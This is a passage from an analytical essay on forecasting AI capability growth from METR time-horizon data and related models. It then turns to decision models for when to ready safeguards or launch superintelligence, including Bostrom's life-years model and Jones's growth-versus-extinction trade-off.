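| METR, November 2026 | 3.6 | 10-fold |
| Kokotajlo | 4 | 8-fold |
| Lifland | 4.5 | 6-fold |
| AISI, cyber tasks | 4.1 to 5.0 | 5- to 8-fold |

Kokotajlo's milestone is an AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers. After seeing Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon this requires from three years to one year. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace. Together with the faster doubling and newer data, this change moved his median for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

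### Acceleration, plateau or slowdown

A doubling time describes past progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight curves would have predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured the curve's errors over the following six months, and repeated this as each new result arrived.

On three of four measures, including the METR horizon, the best forecast came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and one for all other models. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means exponential growth. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. However, several other accelerating curves predicted about as well, and Epoch AI concludes that it can't determine a precise growth rate. Curves that give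 similar forecasts for the next six months may give very different ones for three years ahead.

The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three focus mainly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models by trial and error. METR's November tests suggest a similar divide. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff judged none of the evaluations designed by AI to be useful. If a dangerous capability depends on the kind of judgement needed to design a useful evaluation, it may arrive later than the horizon trend implies.

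Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau fits the data equally well. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons up to November 2025 and found that growth had begun to slow on 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. That comparison is biased towards the S-curve because METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, which does not minimize this error. The S-curve is also flexible enough to follow the last few points more closely, and these dominate the error because their horizons are much longer.

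Later measurements are above this curve. An S-curve begins to slow at half its ceiling, which this one reaches in June 2025. METR's estimates on either side of that date were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 138 for GPT-5, so the ceiling must be roughly three to five hours. Ge and colleagues also fitted a version that multiplies one S-curve for base models by another for reasoning. It follows METR's original exponential until July 2026, which implies a time horizon of about six hours by then. METR had already measured twice that for Opus 4.6 by March.

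Their theoretical argument is harder to dismiss. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves keeps growing rapidly until the last one levels off. Progress can therefore look exponential for years while still depending on new breakthroughs, and the past trend does not guarantee that these will keep coming.

Growth could also slow because computing power does. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and that algorithms improve as laboratories spend more compute E on experiments. Both the horizon and total compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Together these premises give

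$$\frac{d\log Y}{dt} = c\,\frac{d\log(E+C)}{dt}$$

with a constant c. If compute grows half as fast, so does the logarithm of the horizon, and the doubling time doubles.

OpenAI projects that its compute growth will slow from about 2028. On that path, Whitfill and colleagues find that a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and the same horizon at 80% arrives seven years later than on the old trend. These dates now look late, because a working month is only two doublings above a working week, or seven months at the current pace. Horizon growth could still be proportional to compute growth from 2028 onwards, although this assumes that AI systems cannot speed up AI research without more compute.

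### From a trend to a safeguards date

The following illustrative calculation applies three of these forecasts to the laboratory's choice of a safeguards date, using a danger level chosen for easy arithmetic.

1. The 50% horizon in November 2026 is 40 hours, one working week.
2. The capability becomes dangerous at a horizon of 1,280 hours, or 32 working weeks. Since 1,280/40 = 32 = 2⁵, it is five doublings away.
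3. The current horizon is uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or about four standard deviations. The number of doublings still needed, N, therefore gets a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. A forecasting model converts doublings into months. Under the fast model, each doubling takes 3.6 months, so T = 3.6N. Under the long-run model, the pace returns to the average since 2019, so T = 6.5N. Under the slowdown model, the first four doublings take 3.6 months each, which lasts until February 2028, and later ones take 7.2.
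5. With the unequal linear loss, the best date is the 1/(1 + k) quantile of T. For k = 1 this is the median, where N = 5. For k = 9 it is the 10% quantile, where N = 5 − 1.28 = 3.72.

Under the slowdown model, for example, the date for k = 1 is 4 × 3.6 + 1 × 7.2 = 21.6 months.

| Forecasting model | Date for k = 1 | Date for k = 9 | Effect of k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 18.0 months (May 2028) | 13.4 months (January 2028) | 4.6 months |
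| Slowdown | 21.6 months (September 2028) | 13.4 months (January 2028) | 8.2 months |
| Long-run | 32.5 months (August 2029) | 24.2 months (November 2028) | 8.3 months |

Switching between the fast and long-run models moves the date by 14.5 months at k = 1 and 10.8 months at k = 9, more than changing k from 1 to 9 does under either model. Switching between the fast and slowdown models moves it by 3.6 months at k = 1 and not at all at k = 9, because at k = 9 the laboratory would finish its safeguards before the slowdown began. At least for this danger level, a laboratory that considers lateness nine times as bad as earliness can therefore ignore the debate about compute after 2028.

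The result assumes the laboratory knows that the dangerous horizon is 1,280 hours. If it is also unsure about that figure, by a factor of about three in either direction, the standard deviation of N rises to 2. The dates for k = 1 stay the same, but the dates for k = 9 fall to 8.8 months under the fast model and 15.8 under the long-run model. The cost ratio then moves the date by 9 to 17 months and the forecasting model moves it by 7 to 14.5, so neither clearly matters more. Uncertainty about the doubling time within each model matters less, since adding METR's interval would bring the dates for k = 9 forward by only about two weeks.

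### Averaging the models or choosing one

A laboratory that can't decide between the three models can give each a probability of one third and average their distributions of T. The best date is then 22.5 months for k = 1 and 14.2 months for k = 9.

Averaging the three recommended dates, rather than the forecasts, gives the wrong answer. For k = 9 the average date is 17.0 months, by which time the averaged forecast gives a 22% chance that the capability has already arrived, instead of the 10% the laboratory wanted. Nearly all the chance of early arrival comes from the fast and slowdown models, so they should largely determine the date.

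When k = 9, wrongly planning for the long-run pace is much worse than wrongly planning for the fast pace. If the loss from having safeguards ready a month early is 1, the laboratory's regret is 50 if it plans for the long-run pace and the fast model is right, but 8 if it plans for the fast pace and the long-run model is right. The averaged date of 14.2 months has a regret of 0.2 if the fast model is right and 7 if the long-run model is right. At k = 1, the two mistakes are much closer, with regrets of 12 and 9.

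The average can also include the plateau. Suppose the laboratory gives a 20% chance to the horizon never reaching 1,280 hours and divides the other 80% equally among the three models. The date then moves from 22.5 months to 26.0 for k = 1, and from 14.2 to 14.9 for k = 9. The laboratory should drop its plans once it puts the chance of a permanent plateau above 50% if k = 1, or above 90% if k = 9.

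The weights are hard to set. Bayesian model averaging multiplies each model's prior weight by the probability that the model gave to the observed data. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 excludes 196 days, which is evidence that the long-run pace doesn't describe recent years. But the long-run model used here predicts that progress will slow to that rate again, and the slowdown model predicts that the pace will drop in 2028. Data up to 2026 can't do much to confirm or refute either prediction, so the weights rest mostly on judgement.

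Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an example of that judgement. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. At the long-run pace, it would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth might have been faster, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Less than two months later, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative.

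By November the horizon was about 40 hours, roughly what a year of doubling every four months would have produced. A laboratory that had planned around the median forecast would have underestimated the horizon, while one with a high k would have planned around the upper end of the same forecast and been about right.

### How soon a change of pace would show

The laboratory could instead follow one model and switch if the pace changes, but this works only if it notices the change in time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and tests how quickly it would reveal a sudden acceleration.

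They simulated AI systems whose abilities improve along a straight line, then two, four or eight times as fast. They generated benchmark scores with random noise from these abilities, and then estimated the abilities from the scores alone. They fitted a line with one bend to the estimated abilities of the strongest systems, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend exceeded the earlier slope by a large enough factor.

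When noise was moderate and every system accelerated, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average, while the size of the acceleration made little difference.

Two to three months is a long time if the horizon is already doubling every 3.6 months. If that pace doubles, each doubling takes 1.8 months, so the horizon would double about 1.1 to 1.7 times before the alarm. In the example with five doublings to go, that is up to a third of the remaining doublings.

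The alarm is also unreliable. When Ho and colleagues simulated no acceleration at all, the method still reported one in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Suppose the laboratory thinks there is a 5% chance that progress has just accelerated, and that the method never misses an acceleration. By Bayes' rule, an alarm raises the probability to

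$$\frac{0.05 \times 1}{0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.38} = 12\%$$

This would justify an emergency measure for the laboratory with a 10% threshold, but not for the one with a 25% threshold. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

The method detects a bend in the historical data in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase is just short of the twofold threshold, so a laboratory that followed the threshold strictly would have missed an acceleration that Epoch AI and METR now largely agree on.

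### How much warning an explosion would leave

Progress might also speed up gradually, without a clear bend, because better AI systems make AI research faster. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study a simple model of this process in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. Improvements arrive at random times, and each one multiplies the capability of AI software by the same factor, 1 + h. Each improvement also shortens the expected wait for the next one by a fixed proportion. The expected waits form a geometric series, so infinitely many improvements fit into a finite time. The explosion is the date by which they have all arrived, though in reality the model would break down before then.

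Suppose that each improvement doubles capability, the first takes 4.5 months on average, and each later one takes on average 0.76 times as long as the one before. The mean time to the explosion is then 4.5/(1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. Even if every parameter is known exactly, the time each improvement takes is random, so the central 90% of the distribution runs from 9.7 to 31.9 months.

Li and colleagues prove that this relative uncertainty never shrinks. If m is the expected time to the next doubling, the remaining time divided by m has the same distribution at every stage. Its mean is 4.22 and its 5% quantile is 2.148. A laboratory that needs twelve months to respond, and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time, must therefore start while

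$$2.148\,m \ge 12, \quad \text{or} \quad m \ge 5.59 \text{ months}$$

Under the unequal linear loss, a 5% risk of being late corresponds to k = 19. In the illustration, m is only 4.5 months at the start, so it is already too late. METR's 3.6 months cannot substitute for m, because m refers to doublings of software capability, and nobody knows how these translate into doublings of the time horizon.

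They also calculate how long it would take to distinguish an explosion from steady growth. Their imaginary observer has every advantage: it sees each improvement as it happens, knows the initial rate, and knows exactly how fast an explosion would accelerate. If each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by ℓ, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two hypotheses after n improvements is at most about ℓ²n³/6. The number of improvements needed therefore grows like ℓ^(−2/3) as ℓ gets smaller. With a 5% chance of error in each direction, the results are:

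| Effect of each improvement on capability | Improvements needed | Expected time until the test | Time left (5% to 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% gain | 130 | 6.6 months | 9.4 to 10.8 months |
| 10% gain | 30 | 11.4 months | 4.4 to 6.9 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 0.9 to 2.8 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.1 to 0.6 months |

Many small improvements give more warning than a few large ones because they provide more evidence early on. But even with 1% improvements, a laboratory that needs twelve months to respond could not wait for the test. It would have to start responding based on a forecast, or find a faster response.

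Including uncertainty about the parameters changes the forecast again. Li and colleagues use a published range for the strength of the feedback, which gives a 74% chance that an explosion happens. If it does, the median wait in the version without random arrivals is 17.3 months, but there is a 7% chance that the wait exceeds ten years. The tail is heavy enough to make the mean wait infinite, so even a laboratory that is certain an explosion will come cannot use squared error as its loss.

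If practical delays mean that each improvement takes a fixed time to speed up research, capability never becomes infinite in finite time. With a three-month delay and the same feedback, though, the logarithm of capability would still double about every 6.4 months, which is far faster than exponential growth.

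## Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long the world should wait before launching superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. The action is a launch date, since a laboratory that can build a dangerous system can still hold it back. In his model, a launch either kills everyone or succeeds, and success brings medicine that stops people from ageing. The loss is the life-years that people miss.

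Bostrom, a philosopher, counts only people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also counts people who might be born later, which makes extinction a far greater loss, but Bostrom leaves that view for later work. Economic models of the same choice usually value growth in consumption, while Bostrom's values only the length and quality of lives.

### Launch now or never

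In the simplest version of the model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. An immediate launch with probability x of killing everyone would then raise life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds when x is below 97.1%.

Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. The general condition is

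$$x < 1 - \frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}$$

The break-even risk of 97% depends on success raising life expectancy to 1,400 years. If success raised it only to 60 years, the break-even risk would be 33.3%, or 66.7% if life also became twice as good.

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. A patient may do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, so the next version of the model lets the risk of launching fall over time.

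### Waiting for safer systems

Suppose that safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year. With r = −ln(1 − g), the probability of catastrophe at a launch in year t is p(t) = p₀e^(−rt), and the expected number of remaining life-years is

$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0 t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0 t}\,\frac{1-p_0e^{-rt}}{m_1}$$

The first term is life before the launch and the second is life after it. Another year's delay lowers the risk by about rp, which is worth 1,400rp life-years, and people also live through that year. But a share m₀ of them die during it, and each of those loses a 1 − p chance of 1,400 more years. The gains and losses balance at

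$$p^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}, \qquad t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0}{p^*}$$

If the initial risk is below p*, the best choice is to launch at once. The table gives Bostrom's delays for different initial risks, with p* added from the formula.

| Safety progress per year | Launch once risk is below | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now | Never |
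| 0.1% | 93.4% | Now | Now | Now | Now | 16.9 years | 58.1 years |
| 1% | 69.3% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | Now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
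| 99% | 0.5% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

The entry of 31.4 years for 1% progress and a 95% risk corrects the 14.3 years printed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. A reader who rebuilt the model for the paper's online discussion got 31.4, and the formula gives the same result.

The wait is shorter when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. For a given rate of progress, every launch that follows a wait happens at the same risk, however dangerous the system was at first. If progress is 10% a year, the risk at launch is an 18.6% chance of killing everyone.

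The recommendation changes sharply in the row for 1% progress, from launching now at a risk of 50% to waiting 14.3 years at 80%. Here r is 0.01005, so p* is 0.02429/0.03505, or 69.3%. A risk of 50% is already below that. From 80%, the wait is

$$t^* = \frac{\ln(0.8/0.693)}{0.01005} = 14.3 \text{ years}$$

The jump in the launch date exaggerates what is at stake. At a risk of 80%, life expectancy is 280 years if the world launches now and 313 if it waits 14.3 years, so launching too early has a regret of 33 years. At a risk of 50%, life expectancy is 700 years with an immediate launch and 567 with the same wait, so waiting by mistake has a regret of 133 years.

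### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Many people care less about years that are further away. If they discount future years at a rate ρ, the optimal delay becomes

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0\,(m_0+\rho+r)}{m_0-m_1}$$

Discounting future years of life moves the launch later. At a discount rate of 3%, the 1,400 years people can expect after a successful launch are worth 32.6 years today, and the 40 they can expect without one are worth 18.2. A successful launch then offers less than twice what people already have, instead of 35 times as much. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97.1% to 44.2%.

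Better lives after launch move the date earlier. Write A = q₀/(m₀ + ρ) for the value of life without superintelligence, C = q₁/(m₁ + ρ) for the value of life after a successful launch, and B = m₀ + ρ. The launch should then happen when the risk falls to

$$p^* = \frac{B\,(C-A)}{C\,(B+r)}$$

If life becomes twice as good, the highest acceptable risk for a now-or-never launch rises to 72.1%, but the effect on timing levels off as quality rises further. With safety progress of 10% a year and a 3% discount rate, the risk at launch is 15.1% if quality stays the same, 24.7% if it doubles and 32.4% if it rises tenfold. This risk can never exceed B/(B + r), or 34.3%, because even if the gain were infinite, it would be worth waiting to improve the odds of getting it.

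A higher discount rate can shorten the wait if superintelligence would improve quality of life, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner. With an initial risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5 if quality of life stays the same, but shortens it from 7.7 years to 5.7 if quality of life doubles.

The last adjustment in this group makes each extra year worth less than the one before. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot. Bostrom applies a standard utility function to x, the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years:

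$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

The planner then maximises p·u(x_fail) + (1 − p)·u(x_success), where x_fail counts only the years before launch. Bostrom takes γ = 0.26 from studies in health economics. The launch moves later again, and the limit for launching now or never drops to 61.1%.

The table adds these changes one after another, from left to right.

| Initial risk, yearly progress | Basic model | 3% discounting | Quality doubles | Extra years worth less |
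|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 0.1% | Now | 142.3 years | Now | 1.9 years |
| 50%, 1% | Now | 29.1 years | Now | 4.4 years |
| 80%, 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |
| 20%, 10% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | Now | 1.1 years |
| 50%, 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

These value judgements move the launch date by months when safety progress is fast, but can move it by decades when progress is slow. Bostrom says the adjustments do not overturn the basic result. This is true of the lower rows but hard to defend for the first three.

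### Fast to capability, then a short pause

Safety research may speed up once there is a finished system to study. Bostrom therefore divides time into a first phase, before anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and a second, in which developers have it but hold it back. If safety work spends Δt_k years in phase k and reduces risk at rate r_k there, the risk at launch is

$$p = p_0\,\exp\Big(-\sum_k r_k\,\Delta t_k\Big)$$

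In the second phase, progress reduces the risk at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the following five years, and 2% after that. It removes almost half the risk in the first 1.3 years and a quarter to two-fifths of the remainder in the next five. If AGI is available now and the rate for the five-year period is 5%, the best pause is 3.6 months at an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80% or more.

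Across Bostrom's eight scenarios and seven risk levels, a pause is recommended in 44 of the 56 combinations. In 32 of those 44, the pause lasts 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, ending exactly when one of the model's assumed periods ends. The brevity of the pause is therefore almost an input to the model. If the burst of progress lasted three years instead of one, many of the recommended pauses would probably last about three years too.

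Bostrom also lets the planner speed up the first phase, and sums up the resulting advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI would normally arrive in five years, with safety improving by 5% a year until then. At an initial risk of 20%, the best plan is to get AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which puts the launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived. Skipping the first phase helps because a year of safety work achieves more after AGI arrives than before. At an initial risk of 80% or more, the best plan is to keep the full first phase and then pause for at least 2.2 years.

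This advice assumes that the burst of progress comes no matter how quickly the developers reached AGI. If the burst depends on tools and researchers from the earlier years, rushing would reduce the safety that the pause is supposed to deliver. The plan also requires that somebody can stop at the end of a race.

Death rates may change during the pause. If the rate becomes m₀′ once AGI is available, T₁ is the length of the first phase and T₂ the length of the pause, the value of life before launch is

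$$x_{\text{fail}} = \frac{q_0\left(1-e^{-(m_0+\rho)T_1}\right)}{m_0+\rho} + \frac{q_0\,e^{-(m_0+\rho)T_1}\left(1-e^{-(m_0'+\rho)T_2}\right)}{m_0'+\rho}$$

The lower the mortality rate, the later the launch. In the scenario with AGI available now and an initial risk of 80%, the pause grows from 6.3 years to 18.0 if mortality falls to 1/1,400, and to 33.8 if the discount rate is also halved to 1.5%. If mortality doubles, perhaps because weaker AI systems help people make bioweapons, the pause shrinks to 2.6 years.

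### When a pause does harm

In the basic model, any delay without safety progress is harmful if the risk is below 97.1%. At a risk of 20%, each year of such a pause lowers life expectancy by about 27 years out of 1,120. A pause could bring no safety progress if it produced paperwork instead of research, or came so early that there was little to study.

Bostrom lists ways a pause could also raise the risk. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so progress would be explosive once the pause ended. A temporary ban might become permanent, and enforcing it worldwide might require a dangerous concentration of power.

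Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he says the leaders are only months apart, so this pause could hardly last the 1.3 years that is optimal in many of his cells. A government moratorium could last longer, but it has more risk of lasting too long. He also suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed time, while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

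### Extra weight for the worse off

An average life expectancy of 40 years obscures how much the optimal wait varies between people. With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, the basic formula gives an optimal wait of about four months for a person with 10 years left to live and 12.7 years for a person with 60 years left.

Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues the point in words, but a planner could maximise

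$$\sum_i w_i\,E_i(t)$$

where E_i is person i's expected life-years and w_i is larger for the worse off. If the planner weights these two people equally, the best delay is 4.2 years. Doubling the weight of the person with 10 years left cuts it to 2.4. Bostrom expects the same direction for the world as a whole, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

The best launch date depends on who counts as worse off. If a life is full at about seventy and later years add little, the young have more to lose from a failed launch, and the best date is later. Bostrom rejects this view because it mistakes the illness and loneliness of old age for a lack of value in the years themselves. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

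### People not yet born

In the online discussion, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people care about more than their own healthy years. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Oliver Habryka added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. He thinks leaving out future people determines the answer before any modelling is done.

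Bostrom replied that he does not hold the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complex ethics and thinks it useful to work out each part separately, as he had done for the impersonal view in earlier papers. He also expects people's concern for their grandchildren, which favours delay, to roughly cancel their concern for their parents and grandparents. One defender went further and argued that if all possible future people count, the living hardly matter.

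To quantify the dispute, let V be the value that each living person puts on humanity's survival, in years of that person's own life. The planner then maximises E(t) + V(1 − p(t)). With an initial risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the best delay is 8 months if V is zero, and 7.1 years if people value humanity's survival as much as their own 1,400-year life. In a similar test with the same risk and rate of progress, the commenter who corrected the table found that people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy could wait 11 years. This would reduce the risk at launch to about 6%, compared with 18.6% after 8 months. Neither test includes the chance that something else destroys humanity during the wait, which would favour an earlier launch.

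So even a modest concern for the future, far short of counting every possible descendant, lengthens the pause from months to years. Bostrom's reply justifies studying the person-affecting case on its own, but policy should not rest on it alone. Bostrom says this in the paper too, and he does not endorse any particular policy there. Olle Häggström still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which Häggström finds abhorrent. Bostrom agreed with Kulveit that people would probably quote it that way.

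Life expectancy also does not reflect how survival is distributed. The commenter who ran the 10% test noted that killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years counts as an improvement under the simple model, because the average would rise from 40 to 42 years. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that a lottery that kills people on purpose may be wrong for other reasons.

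### Other routes to a longer life

The model assumes that without superintelligence people will keep dying at current rates. Critics proposed longevity medicine or cryonics, which preserves bodies at low temperature in the hope of later revival, as alternatives. One complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates the probability that ageing research succeeds without superintelligence.

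A defender pointed out that the paper does cover falling death rates. Bostrom agreed that success in cryonics or longevity research would justify a longer wait, but noted that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and that longevity research has been slow. He also argued that a long wait exposes people to nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

These replies give reasons for a low probability but no figure. Suppose that a living person has a probability s of reaching the 1,400-year life expectancy by another route. The limit for launching now or never becomes

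$$x < (1-s)\left(1-\tfrac{40}{1400}\right)$$

At s = 10% the limit is 87%, and at s = 30% it is 68%. A small chance of another cure therefore changes little in the simple model. Discounting matters more, because it already lowers the limit to 44%.

### What weighting the cells would add

Every delay calculated so far assumes that the planner knows both the initial risk and the rate of safety progress. Nobody knows these values, and one critic doubted that anyone has any idea how to make superintelligence safe. Bostrom handles this uncertainty by adding tests to the model. He makes the initial risk equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time safety work has removed another 20% of the risk, developers run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. They then update their estimate of the risk by Bayes' rule and decide whether to launch or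 keep working.

In the scenario with AGI available now and 5% progress in the third period, this policy launches after an average of 1.4 years if the initial risk was really 1%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%. Tests raise expected utility by 3.6% over the best fixed pause, which Bostrom puts at 3.9 years. That pause length is doubtful because, without tests, expected utility depends on the prior only through its mean of 50%, and Bostrom's earlier table gives 1.3 years for a known risk of 50%.

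The planner learns the risk from the tests but still knows in advance how fast safety work will reduce it. A regulator has a harder problem when deciding how much computing power to allow without knowing the value of safety research.

Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. His grids are sensitivity tables. They show which action is best if the row and column are true, and contain no information about how likely that is. In the full version of the basic table, 19 of 49 cells recommend launching at once, but that share would change if Bostrom had picked other rows. A posterior would attach a weight w_ij to each cell, and the planner would choose the date that maximises

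$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}(t)$$

At an initial risk of 50%, the best choice in the table is to launch now if safety improves by 1% a year and to wait 3.9 years if it improves by 50% a year. If the two rates are equally likely, the best delay is 3.5 years, well above the 1.9 years obtained by averaging the two recommendations. Launching now has a regret of 531 years of life expectancy if progress would have been fast, while waiting 3.5 years has a regret of only 33 years if progress turns out to be slow. Even a 10% chance of the fast rate justifies a two-year delay. The recommendation to launch now at the 1% rate is therefore fragile, which the table does not show.

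Developers who wait would also see how quickly the risk was falling, and could launch early if safety progress stalled. The weights must apply to combinations of initial risk and rate of safety progress, because if the problem is hard enough to make the initial risk 95%, safety work is unlikely to cut that risk by 50% a year.

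## Growth against catastrophe: economic models

Economists who study the same choice as Bostrom ask how large a risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth in consumption (the goods and services people use).

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that makes everyone richer for as long as it runs but may also kill everyone. The action is T, the number of years to run it. Consumption per person grows at a rate g while the AI is running, from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk. To keep the model simple, Jones, an economist at Stanford, lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever. With N people and a discount rate of ρ, expected welfare is

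$$EU = e^{-\delta T}\,\frac{N}{\rho}\,u\!\left(c_0e^{gT}\right)$$

N and ρ multiply the whole expression, so they do not affect the best T. Another year of AI raises consumption by the proportion g but brings a chance δ of losing everything. The two balance when

$$v(c^*) = \frac{g}{\delta}, \qquad v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}$$

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6 today. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. Society should switch the AI off once v reaches g/δ.

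### Four years or forty

How fast v rises depends on the curvature of the utility function. Jones uses a standard form:

$$u(c) = \bar u + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma} \quad (\gamma \neq 1), \qquad u(c) = \bar u + \ln c \quad (\gamma = 1)$$

A higher γ means extra consumption loses value faster. Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū sets how much better it is to be alive. For each γ, Jones picks the ū that makes v equal to 6 today.

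When γ = 2, v(c) = ūc − 1. Today's consumption is set to 1, where v is 6, so ū must be 7. If the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, society should stop using it when 7c − 1 = 10, or c = 1.57. This takes ln(1.57)/0.1 = 4.5 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.045), or 4.4%. Under logarithmic utility, v(c) = 6 + ln c, which doesn't reach 10 until consumption has risen 55-fold (ln c = 4), after 40 years of AI use.

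| γ | Years of AI at 1% yearly risk | Final consumption | Chance of extinction | Years of AI at 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% | 0 |

Jones calls the two risk levels "completely made up", but the table still shows that whether to start the AI depends on the value of life today, while γ determines how long to continue. At a 2% risk, g/δ is 5, which is below today's value of life of 6, so society should never start. The break-even risk is 10%/6, or 1.7% a year, for all three values of γ.

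The curvature γ therefore selects a loss function from a family, as the cost ratio k did in the choice of a safeguards date. Two planners who agree about the growth and the danger can choose durations 35 years apart because one uses γ = 1 and the other γ = 2. The next table gives welfare per person, e^(−δT)u(c), for several durations at a 1% risk, measured in years of today's consumption.

| Years of AI | Welfare if γ = 1 | Welfare if γ = 2 | Largest regret |
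|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0.70 |
| 4.5 | 6.17 | 6.08 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 6.33 | 6.00 | 0.37 |
| 15 | 6.46 | 5.83 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 6.70 | 4.68 | 1.40 |

The minimax-regret choice is about 15 years, with a 14% chance of extinction. A planner who thinks the two values of γ are equally likely should choose about 10 years. The largest regret at 15 years is about 4% of welfare, similar in relative terms to the compromise on the safeguards date. The loss is still large, because losing 4% of welfare here is as bad as an extra 4% chance that everyone dies.

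### What infinite wealth is worth

When γ is above 1, u(c) never exceeds ū however rich people become, so unlimited consumption can add at most 1/(γ − 1) to utility. At γ = 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7. An AI that made everyone infinitely rich would therefore raise utility by a sixth, and gambling on that gain would put the current 6 at risk. Logarithmic utility has no upper bound, so a large enough gain in consumption can justify any risk short of certain extinction.

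A ceiling on utility matters only if it is fairly close. Utility is also bounded at γ = 1.01, but the bound is 106, and the results are almost the same as under logarithmic utility, which has no bound.

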